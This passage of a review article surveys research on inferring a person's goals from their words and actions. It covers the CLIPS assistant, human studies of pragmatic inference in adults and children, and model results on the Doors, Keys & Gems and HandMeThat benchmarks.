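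CLIPS can sometimes help without settling on a goal. In one puzzle, the person asks for a yellow key while walking toward a red one, and three gems on the left side of the maze remain plausible goals. CLIPS picks up the yellow key on the left, which is useful for reaching any of them. In the puzzle with two red doors, it unlocks the door that leads to both likely gems. The people who rated the puzzles also handled this case sensibly.

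In the household example, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. The request rules out the four goals that involve only plates, leaving eight. Goals with one or two places are very unlikely, because the person wouldn't need a third plate. If the goal were four places, the person would still need another plate and might well have asked for it. The most likely goals are therefore three places with cutlery, with or without bowls. Both require three forks and three knives, so the assistant doesn't have to choose between them yet.

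### The comparison systems

To find out how much each kind of evidence contributed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two reduced versions of CLIPS. One updated its probabilities using only the words, and the other used only the actions. Both kept the rest of the system, including the planner and the rule for choosing how to help.

They also built a literal listener, which considers every command the robot could carry out in the current state and uses a language model to judge how well each one fits the instruction. It does not consider what the person has done or wants. In the grid, a "naive" version picks at random among the objects that fit the command, while an "efficient" version satisfies the command with the least effort.

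In the grid, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the literal listener's task easier by removing the person's half of each joint instruction, so it received only the part addressed to the robot. But the literal assistant stopped helping once it had carried out the command, and the person had to do the rest alone. Its plans were therefore long partly because it stopped early, in addition to any misunderstanding of the request.

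The last comparison system was GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It took part only in the grid puzzles.

One hundred people in the United States also judged the grid puzzles. Each saw 15 of the 30, which gave 50 sets of answers per puzzle. They watched an animation of the person's movements, read the instruction and ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal. They then ticked the keys the robot should pick up or the doors it should unlock.

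### Results

The table below shows the results for the grid puzzles. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys or doors that were among the best choices, and recall is the share of the best choices that the assistant made. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means reaching the gem took 26% longer. The last two columns show how closely each system's answers correlated with the average human answers.

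| | Probability of true goal | Help: precision | Help: recall | Plan length | Match with people: goals | Match with people: help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
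| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |

No system could have scored 1 on the first measure, because some puzzles do not contain enough information to identify the gem. If three gems fit the evidence equally well, the best possible score is one third. Guessing at random among four gems scores 0.25, and GPT-4V and the version that used only actions did barely better than that.

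Words contributed much more than actions in these puzzles. The version that used only words chose most of the right keys and doors, since people often name what they need next when they give an instruction. Adding the person's actions, as CLIPS does, raised recall from 0.83 to 0.97 and the probability of the true goal from 0.55 to 0.74. The person had to put in 18% more effort with the words-only assistant than with CLIPS, and 46% more with the actions-only one.

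In the one grid puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong gem, the person had taken an inefficient route to the true goal.

In the home, CLIPS had a larger lead in inferring the goal:

| | Probability of true goal | Help: precision | Help: recall | Plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
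| Literal listener | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

CLIPS brought everything the person needed and some unnecessary items. The words-only version also brought nearly everything needed, but about 40% of what it chose was unnecessary. Someone who hears "forks and knives" without having seen the plates can't tell how many to bring. The study included no human ratings for the home problems, so it is unclear how well people would have done on them.

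### How closely CLIPS matched people

CLIPS's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, while a typical participant's correlated at 0.85 and 0.87. CLIPS could be closer to the average than most individuals were because averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers.

CLIPS gave the true gem a probability of 0.74 and people gave it 0.67, but with only 30 puzzles the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.04, so the gap could easily be due to chance. CLIPS had a clearer lead in choosing how to help, but it also had information about costs that the participants may have lacked. For example, it assumes that picking up a key costs the person five times as much as it costs the robot. The participants' instructions were effectively the same as the rules in GPT-4V's prompt, which don't mention any costs.

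Participants also had little incentive to express uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted accurate but calibrated answers, so they gave a participant who ticked N gems a bonus of 1/N points if the true gem was among them and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks one gem is 60% likely and another 40% likely can expect 0.6 points for ticking only the first and 0.5 for ticking both. Ticking several gems never has a higher expected bonus than ticking only the most likely one. The bonus was only one dollar per 30 points, and participants may not have worked out how to maximize it. Still, a human average of 60% for a gem could mean that most people were sure of it, rather than that each was 60% confident.

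### How the test favored CLIPS

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, based on the kinds of communication they had seen in exploratory studies. In many of the problems, they deliberately made the instruction ambiguous on its own, which favors any system that can use context. The results are good evidence that combining words and actions helps in such cases, but they don't measure how often everyday requests are ambiguous in this way.

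Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also chose some of CLIPS's settings to suit the problems. None of the instructions in the home mentioned the speaker's own actions, so they had CLIPS ignore every possible command that did. They also gave it different initial expectations about the rationality parameter in the home, to match the less efficient behavior there. Instead of its usual search for plans, CLIPS used a formula they had worked out by hand for household tasks, based on the number of items and movements still needed. These choices are reasonable engineering, but an assistant in an unfamiliar home would not have them worked out in advance.

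A more serious limitation is that no real person received help. After the instruction, a simulated person took over, following a prepared plan when possible and otherwise an approximately optimal joint plan for the true goal. If the robot's behavior became ten times as probable under random action as under a joint plan for the true goal, the simulated person carried on alone.

CLIPS assumes that people act on a joint plan, and the simulated person did. The plan lengths therefore measure how well CLIPS helps a partner who largely fits its assumptions. A real person might change plans, wait to see what the robot does, or correct it by saying, "No, the other one." Such corrections would probably help all the systems that use language, and might reduce CLIPS's lead.

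The main results also come from an assistant that stopped learning once it had heard the last instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues froze its probabilities at that point so that it would have the same information as the human participants. When they let the assistants keep watching, the actions-only version improved dramatically:

| Assistant that keeps watching | Help: precision | Help: recall | Plan length |
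|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Actions only, grid | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| CLIPS, home | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Actions only, home | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

In the grid, recall for the actions-only assistant rose from 0.40 to 0.90, and its plans became shorter than those of the words-only assistant. In the home, the actions-only assistant's plans were shorter on average than those of CLIPS, though that average includes one problem in which CLIPS and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. Speech still helped, mainly because it let CLIPS choose well from the start instead of waiting for the person's next steps to reveal the goal. The frozen version of CLIPS did almost as well as the one that kept watching, so it could be useful to a robot that loses sight of the person after hearing a request.

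### GPT-4V and later models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a November 2023 preview of GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images. They gave it the rules, the instruction and the final frame of the animation, without worked examples, and recorded one answer per puzzle. The prompt asked for the most likely gem, whereas human participants could tick several. A single choice cannot express uncertainty, so GPT-4V's correlation with the average human answer is hard to interpret.

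GPT-4V's written explanations suggest that much of its trouble came from misreading the image. It referred to labels that did not exist and failed to identify which doors blocked which gems. In one puzzle, it inferred from a request for a red key that the person wanted the red gem. Yet its reasoning was often coherent given its reading of the maze. For instance, it took into account that a person needs a key to open a door and reach the gem behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze.

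No one seems to have published a rerun of the 30 puzzles with a newer model. The CLIPS results cannot be repeated exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn curie, the language model that CLIPS used in the grid. But Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues have released their code, the problems, the recorded actions and instructions, and the animations from the human study, so other researchers could test current models on the same material.

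Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. They used 30 two-player Doors, Keys & Gems mazes and recruited 20 new participants to rate how likely each gem was to be the goal. They compared the average ratings with the outputs of several models, including their own system, LIRAS. In LIRAS, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the rules and images into symbols, and an inverse planner infers the goal.

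| | Correlation with human goal ratings |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 |
| LIRAS | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given symbols | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given images | 0.11 |

One half of the participants' answers correlated with the other half's at 0.73, so o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, matched people about as well as they matched each other. Its correlation was far above GPT-4V's 0.10 in the earlier study, but the two studies used different mazes and participants, and the new task did not center on an ambiguous spoken request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had predicted that symbols would help language models. They did help Gemini, but it still did much worse than the inverse planner working from the same kind of symbols.

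OpenAI's o3 was less reliable when the rules changed. In a single-player version where a key could open any number of doors, its correlation with people was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for LIRAS. Tan Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis from May 2025, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, still describes CLIPS as much more reliable than language models on their own. The comparison with GPT-4V supports that claim for an older model, but o3's result in the two-player mazes suggests it may not hold for newer ones.

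In tests from 2026, models had mixed results on the separate skills that the puzzles require. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) asked models to find the shortest path through 100 mazes shown as images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved only about 30, but it solved 90% when given the mazes as text grids. The successful models typically converted the image into a text grid and then searched it step by step, which took GPT-5.5 about 2,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per solved maze.

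GPT-5.5 did much worse at tracing paths through mazes in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual tasks. Neither it nor Claude Fable 5 solved any of the five maze problems, while people solved all five. The difference may depend on how easily a model can copy the maze into text. The CLIPS puzzles are drawn on regular grids, so they are probably closer to the mazes that GPT-5.5 could solve.

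Inferring where someone else is going is also a different skill from finding a path. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading models on it with standard planning problems. Each model was given part of a sequence of actions and chose among possible goals. The models did worse with longer plans and longer lists of goals, even in familiar settings. They seemed to get the rules right but to have trouble combining many observations. This weakness may matter less in the CLIPS puzzles, which have only four goals each.

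Newer models are better equipped for the language side of the task. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models had to follow building instructions that left out some details. All of them filled the gaps from context, without examples or an explanation of how to do it. When the speaker was unreliable, the models still leaned toward the interpretation that context made plausible, but some of their actions began to look like guesses. People in the same situation also varied. Some kept to the plausible interpretation but with less confidence, and others started to answer at random.

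## How people infer goals from what others say and do

The 100 people who rated the CLIPS puzzles were given both the movements and the instruction, so we can't tell from their answers how much each contributed. An earlier experiment by Ying and colleagues lets us compare their effects, because half of the participants weren't told what the speaker had said.

### Watching a team with and without the instruction

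Ying and colleagues showed 120 people in the United States animations of a human and a robot in Doors, Keys & Gems, the kind of maze later used to test CLIPS. The human wanted one of four gems and could ask the robot to unlock doors or hand over keys. For 60 participants, every scene opened with an instruction such as "Pass me the blue key." The other 60 saw the same animations without the instructions. Each participant watched 10 of the 20 scenes, which were set in 6 mazes, so each group gave about 30 sets of answers per scene.

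Each animation had four or five judgment points, the first before anyone moved. Participants ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal, and Ying and colleagues divided the probability equally among the ticked gems, so if a participant ticked two, each got 0.5.

Participants earned a bonus based on the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the real goal, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better. If someone thinks one gem is 60% likely to be the goal and another 40% likely, ticking only the first has an expected score of 0.8, because it scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong. Ticking both scores 0.5 either way. With two possible gems, ticking only one has a better expected score only when its probability is above 75%. This gave participants a reason to express their doubts, unlike the bonus in the CLIPS study.

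In one scene, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The red gem is closer to the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue door. The human says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

Before anyone moves, people who have heard the instruction think the yellow and blue gems are the most likely goals, because someone who wanted the green gem would not need a door opened and someone who wanted the red gem would have asked for the other door. People who have not heard the instruction have no evidence yet, so they treat all four gems as about equally likely.

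By step 10, the robot is moving toward a key, and by step 20 it has picked up the blue one. People who didn't hear the instruction now consider the red gem less likely, but they still think the human might want the green one. From step 30, when the robot unlocks the blue door, their answers largely agree with those of people who heard the instruction. The human then walks toward the blue gem, which shows that the goal is the blue gem rather than the yellow one.

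The averages over all 20 scenes follow a similar course:

| Probability of true goal | First judgment | Middle judgment | Last judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instruction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instruction | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Without the instruction, people started at about chance, which is 0.25 with four gems. The instruction roughly doubled the probability they gave to the true goal at the start, but made almost no difference by the end. Inferring the goal sooner is a large benefit for an assistant, because there may be little left to help with by the time the human is walking up to a gem.

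When people had heard the instruction, the actions in the first half of a scene raised the probability only from 0.51 to 0.56. An observer who has heard "unlock the blue door" learns little more from seeing a robot fetch a blue key. People still needed the later actions, because there was often more than one gem behind the door named in the instruction. The instruction also made people agree more, as the standard deviation of their answers was 0.150 with it and 0.188 without it.

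Ying and colleagues then compared these answers with their model, which multiplies the likelihoods of the instruction and the actions. The model's goal probabilities correlated with the average human answers at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instruction, and at 0.925 when neither did. The correlation fell to 0.87 when people had the instruction but the model had only the actions.

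They adjusted only one number to fit the data, the amount of noise in the team's actions, and set it to the equivalent of a β of 1 for both groups. The good fit does not depend on careful tuning, because the correlations stayed high over a wide range of other values.

### Treating the team as a single mind

Ying and colleagues model the team as having one goal and one joint plan, so with four gems the observer needs only four plans and can compute the exact probability of each. The approach comes from a theory of cooperation called the Imagined We, in which each member of a group infers what "we" want from what the group has done so far, then acts on that inference. This can lead members who start with different ideas of the goal to agree on one.

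Ying and colleagues acknowledge the oddity that a single mind has no need to tell itself the plan, and this also affects the model's arithmetic. Suppose the request to unlock the blue door is ten times as probable if the goal is the blue gem as if it is the red one, and the same is true of the robot fetching the blue key. The model multiplies the two ratios and favors the blue gem by 100 to 1. But if the robot fetches the key only because the human asked for the door, the fetching reveals nothing more about what the human wants, and the odds should stay at 10 to 1. The robot's movements are still useful evidence for an observer who missed the request, because they reflect what the human said.

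People may not always have seen the team as a single mind. In the blue-door scene without the instruction, the model had ruled out the green gem by step 20, while people had not. Waiting is penalized 60% as much as any other action in these mazes, so a team that wanted the green gem would have left the robot standing still. The model therefore assumes that the robot fetches a key only if the team needs its help. People might have considered that the robot had misunderstood or was acting on its own, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

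The experiment was also a weak test of the shortcut. Ying and colleagues created the action sequences with an automated planner and some editing by hand, so the teams probably behaved much as if they shared a plan. Showing people a robot that went to the wrong door and had to be corrected would give better evidence of whether they reason about the two minds separately.

The model also assumes that the speaker is thinking of the best plan for each gem and mentions all of the robot's important actions in it. It does not account for a person who forgets one of these actions or has a slightly worse plan in mind. CLIPS later relaxed this by letting the speaker mention only some of the plan. Ying and colleagues also noticed that the inferences could go wrong if the human stood idle for a few extra steps.

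### Considering what the speaker could have done alone

Before these models existed, psychologists had found that listeners use a speaker's physical situation to interpret a request. Hanna and Tanenhaus (2004), in *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task*, tracked the eye movements of people who were helping a cook follow a recipe. Some ingredients and utensils were in the helper's area, which the cook could not reach, and others were in the cook's area, which both could reach.

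Faust (2014) describes the procedure in a summary with the same title. The 12 helpers sat with a research assistant who played the cook and wore sunglasses, presumably to hide the cook's gaze. At certain points, the cook asked for something like "the cake mix". Either the only matching package was on the helper's side, or a second one was on the cook's side. The cook's hands were sometimes empty and sometimes busy with the previous step.

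A cook with empty hands could pick up the nearer package, so a request for help suggests the one that is out of reach, whereas a cook with full hands might want either. The helpers' eye movements fitted this reasoning. When there were two packages and the cook's hands were full, the helpers considered both sides of the table, starting while the cook was still naming the object. The cook's situation therefore seems to affect how helpers interpret a request from the start, rather than only correcting a mistaken first guess.

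However, the procedure may have contributed to the effect. The experimenters had told the helpers beforehand to move things from the cook's area when the cook was in the middle of something. The wording of the request also differed when the cook was busy. It began with "Oh, and first could you", and Faust points out that these words could have been a clue.

Young children make similar inferences. Collins, Graham and Chambers (2012), in *Preschoolers' sensitivity to speaker action constraints to infer referential intent*, asked 58 children aged 3 and 4 to fetch objects from a toy house that held eight. They varied whether the speaker's hands were full and whether the request fitted one object or several. In both age groups, whether the speaker's hands were full affected where the children looked and what they chose.

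*Social Pragmatics* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2019) tested even less informative requests in four experiments with 112 children aged 4 and 5. A puppet said "Can you help me?" without indicating whom it was asking, or "Can you pass me that one?" without indicating which object it wanted. The children's responses suggest that they compared how much effort each action would take for each person involved. If the puppet could easily get one object but not the other, asking for help makes more sense for the second. CLIPS does a version of this when it accounts for how the effort an action takes differs between the human and the robot.

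In these experiments, the listener considers what the speaker is able to do. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, asked whether a gesture can replace the words entirely. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table held an object of type A, and the other held an A and a B. The animal turned to the table with both objects and asked for one of them by a made-up name. If it had wanted an A, it could have made that clear by turning to the table with only an A, so it probably wanted the B. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the friend with glasses.

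Participants chose the B 80% of the time when the animal looked at the table and spoke, and 81% of the time when it only looked, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the animal pointed, they chose the B 79% of the time with speech and 77% without. In a second experiment, a barrier kept the animal from seeing the table that held only an A, so it could not have chosen to turn to that table. Participants then picked the B 51% of the time, compared with 67% without the barrier. In three more experiments, participants drew the inference less often when the animal's behavior was not fully intentional.

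Bohn and Frank's results from 231 adults are good evidence that people reason about gestures much as they reason about sentences, as a single formula for both would predict. They are weaker evidence about how people combine gestures with words. Because the name was made up, the words could not favor either object, so there was no reason to expect that adding them to a gesture would help.

### Hearing a need and watching a hand

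In *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations*, McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025) varied both what a person said and how the person moved. Participants saw a hand from above with two objects in front of it, such as a donut and a hammer. They heard the person state a need that only one object could satisfy, such as "I'm really hungry!" The hand then reached toward the left object, toward the right object or between them, and vanished partway after less than half a second. Participants clicked where they had last seen the fingertip.

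Participants placed the hand too close to the object that would satisfy the person's need. This error was more robust when the hand had moved between the objects than when it was clearly heading for one of them. Bayes' rule predicts this, because prior expectations have more influence when the evidence is vague. Each of the three experiments had 54 participants. In the first, before the hand moved, participants had to work out which object the person might want. In the second, they only listened, and the error was smaller but still present.

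The third experiment tested whether the word "hungry" simply draws attention to the donut. The person said things like "I'm really not hungry!", which would also bring food to mind, and participants had to identify the object the person did not want. The error did not appear, so people seem to have used the remark as information about what the person was about to do.

No one asked these participants to infer probabilities, so the result suggests that words affect how people perceive actions even outside a deliberate reasoning task. But the result doesn't show that people multiply likelihoods, because any process in which expectations influence perception more when the view is unclear could produce the same pattern.

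### Multiplying the evidence or averaging it

Bohn, Tessler and colleagues (2021) directly compared multiplication with an alternative in *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words*. Children aged 2 to 5 played a picture-book game on a tablet. In the game, an animal stands between two tables, one of which is empty. It comments on both tables and leaves, and while it is away a second object appears on the empty table. The animal returns and asks for something with a made-up name, such as "wug".

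Suppose the first object is a duck and the new one is unfamiliar. The child has reason to pick the unfamiliar object both because the animal would probably have said "duck" if it wanted the duck and because people tend to talk about things that are new to them. The first reason depends on whether the child knows the word for the familiar object, so Bohn and colleagues used 12 objects ranging from a duck to a chess pawn. In half of the conditions, the familiar object was the new one, so the two reasons favored different objects.

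Bohn and colleagues first measured how strongly 148 children responded to each kind of information. They then used Bayes' rule to predict how 220 other children would respond when all of it was present. The predictions explained 79% of the variation across ages and conditions (a correlation of about 0.89). This is stronger evidence than an equally high correlation from a model fitted to the answers it predicts, because the predictions did not use the second group's answers.

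In the alternative model, children draw two separate conclusions and take a weighted average. The difference matters most when both reasons favor the same object. If each reason alone would make that object 70% likely, any weighted average is also 70%. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for that object and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the other, which makes the first about 84% likely.

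For a fair comparison, Bohn and colleagues let both models use the data from all the children. The multiplication model explained 87% of the variation, compared with 78% for the averaging model, and made the children's answers about 200 million times as probable. Letting the averaging model's weights change with age did not increase the variation it explained. Three other models that each left out one kind of information did much worse.

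Older children were more sensitive to each kind of information, but the same rule for combining it worked at every age. Bohn and colleagues recruited all their participants at one museum in San José, California, where most families are well educated, and they expect this sensitivity to differ across cultures. The game also differs from goal inference in a maze, because what the animal had seen mattered more than any movement toward a goal. The study is still the best evidence here that people combine social evidence by something like multiplication, because the alternative rule used the same information.

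### What a high correlation can show

The averaging model explained 78% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.88, even though it was clearly the worse model. High correlations are easy to reach when many of the answers are obvious. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, a model with no access to the instruction still correlated at 0.87 with the judgments of people who had heard it, partly because the later actions revealed the goal with or without the instruction. The rise from 0.87 to 0.965 when the model used both words and actions is therefore stronger evidence for combining them than the 0.965 itself.

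A correlation also doesn't measure differences in overall confidence. It can be perfect even if a model's probabilities are always further from chance than people's, provided the two rise and fall together. Ying and colleagues' model tended to be more confident than people. With the instruction, it initially gave the true goal a probability of 0.64, while people gave it 0.51.

A model that reproduced people's answers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people judged the goals of moving figures in 100 animations without speech. The average answers of one half of the participants correlated at 0.92 with those of the other half, but people identified the goals correctly only 78% of the time.

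*Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021) shows how two quite different accounts can fit the same answers. Sixty participants saw pairs of displays, each with four colored shapes. A speaker described one shape in each display but had a blind spot that hid one of the four positions. Participants had to infer which shapes the speaker meant and where the blind spot was. The speaker took no actions, so the experiment concerns only what people infer from words and a scene.

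Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez compared two models. Both assume that speakers only describe shapes they can see, but only the first takes into account why the speaker chose those words. Suppose a display has a red circle, a blue circle, a star and a square, and the speaker says "the circle". In the first model, one of the circles is probably hidden from the speaker, because a speaker who could see both would normally have added a color. To use invented but plausible numbers, if a speaker who sees one circle leaves out the color half the time and one who sees both leaves it out one time in 20, the probability that a circle is hidden is 0.83.

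The missing color does not affect the second model's inference. In this model, a speaker who sees two circles is twice as likely to be talking about a circle as one who sees only one. The model therefore assigns only a 0.33 probability to one of the circles being hidden, so the models make different predictions about the blind spot.

When people were asked which shape the speaker meant, both models correlated with their average answers at 0.99. Most of the descriptions fitted only one shape, so people had little need to think about what the speaker knew. When they were asked about the blind spot, the correlation was 0.95 for the first model and only 0.56 for the second. The question about shapes would have given no evidence on its own about whether people were reasoning about the speaker's knowledge.

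The correlation of 0.95 is also for answers averaged across participants. Individual participants' answers about the blind spot correlated with the first model at 0.59 on average, and with the second at 0.35. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez averaged the answers to remove noise, since participants had to express their confidence by positioning a marker on a square. Noise could explain the whole gap between 0.59 and 0.95. If everyone followed the model but made independent errors large enough to lower the individual correlation to 0.59, averaging 30 people's answers would raise it to about 0.97.

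But the same average could arise in other ways. As with the ratings of the CLIPS puzzles, an average can look undecided when people are each sure of different answers. Some people might also use simple rules whose errors cancel out in the average. Individual answers can help tell these cases apart. The 0.59 and 0.35 do show that the typical participant was closer to the first model than to the second, but much of each person's behavior remains unexplained.

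A model could fit every individual's answers without matching the steps they took to reach them. Bohn and colleagues describe their model as an account of what children compute, and do not strongly claim that its parameters are psychologically real. People might approximate Bayes' rule with shortcuts that give nearly the same results in simple scenes.

A better test is to change something that matters in only one account. In a second experiment, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez varied how often the speaker had used unnecessary words such as "large" in three earlier displays. The speaker then used a size word that might or might not have been necessary. If the speaker had been concise, people inferred from the word that the speaker could see a second shape of the same kind, and they used this to locate the blind spot. They could not locate it if the speaker had been wordy. The second model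 cannot explain this difference because it leaves out how the speaker chooses words. Each participant judged the blind spot only once, so the correlation of 0.85 between the first model and these judgments again describes groups rather than individuals.

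## Household requests that only the speaker's earlier actions explain

The experiments with people involved only a few possible goals at a time. *HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is a larger test for machines, in which a robot has to work out which of more than 200 household objects a person wants. The robot reads a record of what the person has done, followed by a request that often leaves out key information. For example, a person takes fruit out of the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop and asks for "that one on the table", meaning the knife, to slice the fruit.

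Most systems researchers have tested on HandMeThat do not apply Bayes' rule. Some are neural networks trained on thousands of examples, and others are general language models that reason about the request in words. Their results therefore give some idea of how well a system can infer what a person wants without calculating a posterior.

### How the simulated person chooses what to ask for

A program generates every episode, including the person's actions and words. The goals come from BEHAVIOR-100, a collection of household tasks such as bottling fruit and packing picnics. Wan and colleagues turned these tasks into 69 templates, which give more than 300,000 different goals when filled in with particular objects. A planner finds an efficient series of steps to reach the goal, 25 on average. After an average of 15 steps, the program stops the person and has them ask for help.

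The simulated person first decides what the robot should do, weighing how much a task would help against how complicated it is to describe:

P(m | s, g) ∝ exp(3U − 1.5c)

Here m is the task the person has in mind, s is the current state and g is the goal. U is the number of steps the task would save, averaged over all the objects that fit its description. c is the complexity of the description, which goes up by 1 for a detail such as "in the sink" and by up to 3 for the type of object.

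Suppose any knife would save the person three steps, and the sink holds one knife and five useless objects. "A knife" has a U of 3 and a c of 3, so its exponent is 4.5. "Something in the sink" is simpler to describe, with a c of 1, but its U is only 0.5 because just one of the six objects is useful, so its exponent is 0. The person is therefore about 90 times as likely to settle on "a knife" as on "something in the sink".

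The person then chooses words for the task according to rational speech act theory, with a penalty for each extra detail. The person can leave out any part of the description, so "the knife in the sink" may become "the one in the sink" or just "that".

The speaker in this model assumes that the listener already knows the goal, and so sometimes leaves out a word that a robot would need. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the listener should instead be uncertain about the goal, but the calculation would be intractable with so many possible goals.

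### The four levels

Wan and colleagues sort the requests into four levels according to what it takes to identify the right object:

| Level | What identifies the object | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | The person wants the knife in the sink and asks for "the knife in the sink". |
| 2 | The words and the person's goal | The person puts a document in a box and asks for "the dusty one". |
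| 3 | The words, the goal and what else the person could have said | The person is putting away books and a coat and asks for "that from the sofa". |
| 4 | Nothing the robot has been told | The person needs one more fruit for a picnic, and the refrigerator holds several kinds. |

In the level 2 example, the room contains more than 30 dusty objects, but only one is a document. A robot that infers the person is boxing up documents can find the right object.

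In the level 3 example, there are books all over the room, including one on the sofa, and the only coat is also on the sofa. Either a book or the coat would help. Someone who wanted the coat could have said "the coat", but someone who wanted a particular book would need to say where it was, so the robot should bring the book from the sofa. The same reasoning identifies the friend with glasses and no hat.

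At level 4, any fruit would complete the picnic, but the person wants a particular one, so the robot can only guess or ask.

Some level 3 requests also had no clear answer, partly because the imagined listener knew too much. In other cases, the earlier actions didn't show what the person wanted. For example, someone packing a picnic who had handled only fruit might want either milk or juice next. Wan and colleagues therefore released a second version with 116,146 episodes, 25 goal templates and only requests to bring an object. They also changed where the person stops, so that the earlier actions make the next object more predictable. The scores below are for this version.

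### Inferring the intention before choosing an action

In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a method called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning). The system first decides which object the person wants, then plans how to fetch it. An optional step before these two, called plan recognition, predicts the part of the person's goal that the request serves, such as "all books inside the box".

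FISER has two forms. One is a small neural network with about 4.7 million parameters, trained on the correct object for each episode as well as the correct actions. The other is a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI. The model has to answer "Which object do you think the human is asking for?" before it lists actions. The prompt includes a worked answer to a request for "the dusty one", explaining that the person has been handling documents and is probably asking for another.

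The network learns from examples to score the possible objects, and GPT-4 Turbo reasons in ordinary sentences. Unlike CLIPS, neither form calculates a posterior from separate models of how people plan and speak. Both pass a single best guess to the planning stage. This approach is much easier to apply to hundreds of objects, but the system can't choose an action that would suit several likely goals or work out whether a question would be worth asking.

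The table shows the percentage of requests that each system fulfilled on its only attempt:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| Simple rule: bring the same kind of object as before | 100 | 64 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, told the 25 possible goals and given an example | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| The same, with the FISER questions | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 |
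| Network without FISER | 78 | 55 | 36 | 38 |
| Network with FISER | 89 | 74 | 52 | 43 |
| Network with FISER and plan recognition | 72 | 74 | 52 | 51 |

Averaged over the four levels, the network with FISER fulfilled 64.5% of the requests, compared with about 38% for GPT-4 Turbo with the FISER questions. Asking GPT-4 Turbo about the person's intention made no real difference at level 1, where the words are enough, but raised its scores by 5 to 11 percentage points at the other three levels. Wan and colleagues seem to have tested GPT-4 Turbo on only about 100 requests per level, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, though scores rose at all three levels.

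The intermediate step helped the network more, raising its level 2 score from 55% to 74%. Part of the gain may come from extra training information, because only the network with FISER was given the correct object as a separate answer.

Wan and colleagues also trained one FISER network as a whole and another as two separate parts, giving both the same answers to learn from. The two versions scored almost the same at level 2. Separate training mainly helped at level 1, where it raised the score from 74% to 89%. The gain at level 2 therefore came almost entirely from training the network to predict the object, rather than from separating the two kinds of reasoning.

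Plan recognition improved the network's score only at level 4, from 43% to 51%, and lowered it from 89% to 72% at level 1. Wan and colleagues suggest that predicting the larger goal is a distraction when the request is already clear, but that when the request is unclear, it helps the network learn what people are likely to want.

### GPT-5 with the same questions

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. In October 2026, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues tested four others in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, of which OpenAI's GPT-5 was the strongest. They ran 400 episodes, 100 at each level, three times each. In each run, the model saw two solved examples and then had one attempt of at most seven steps.

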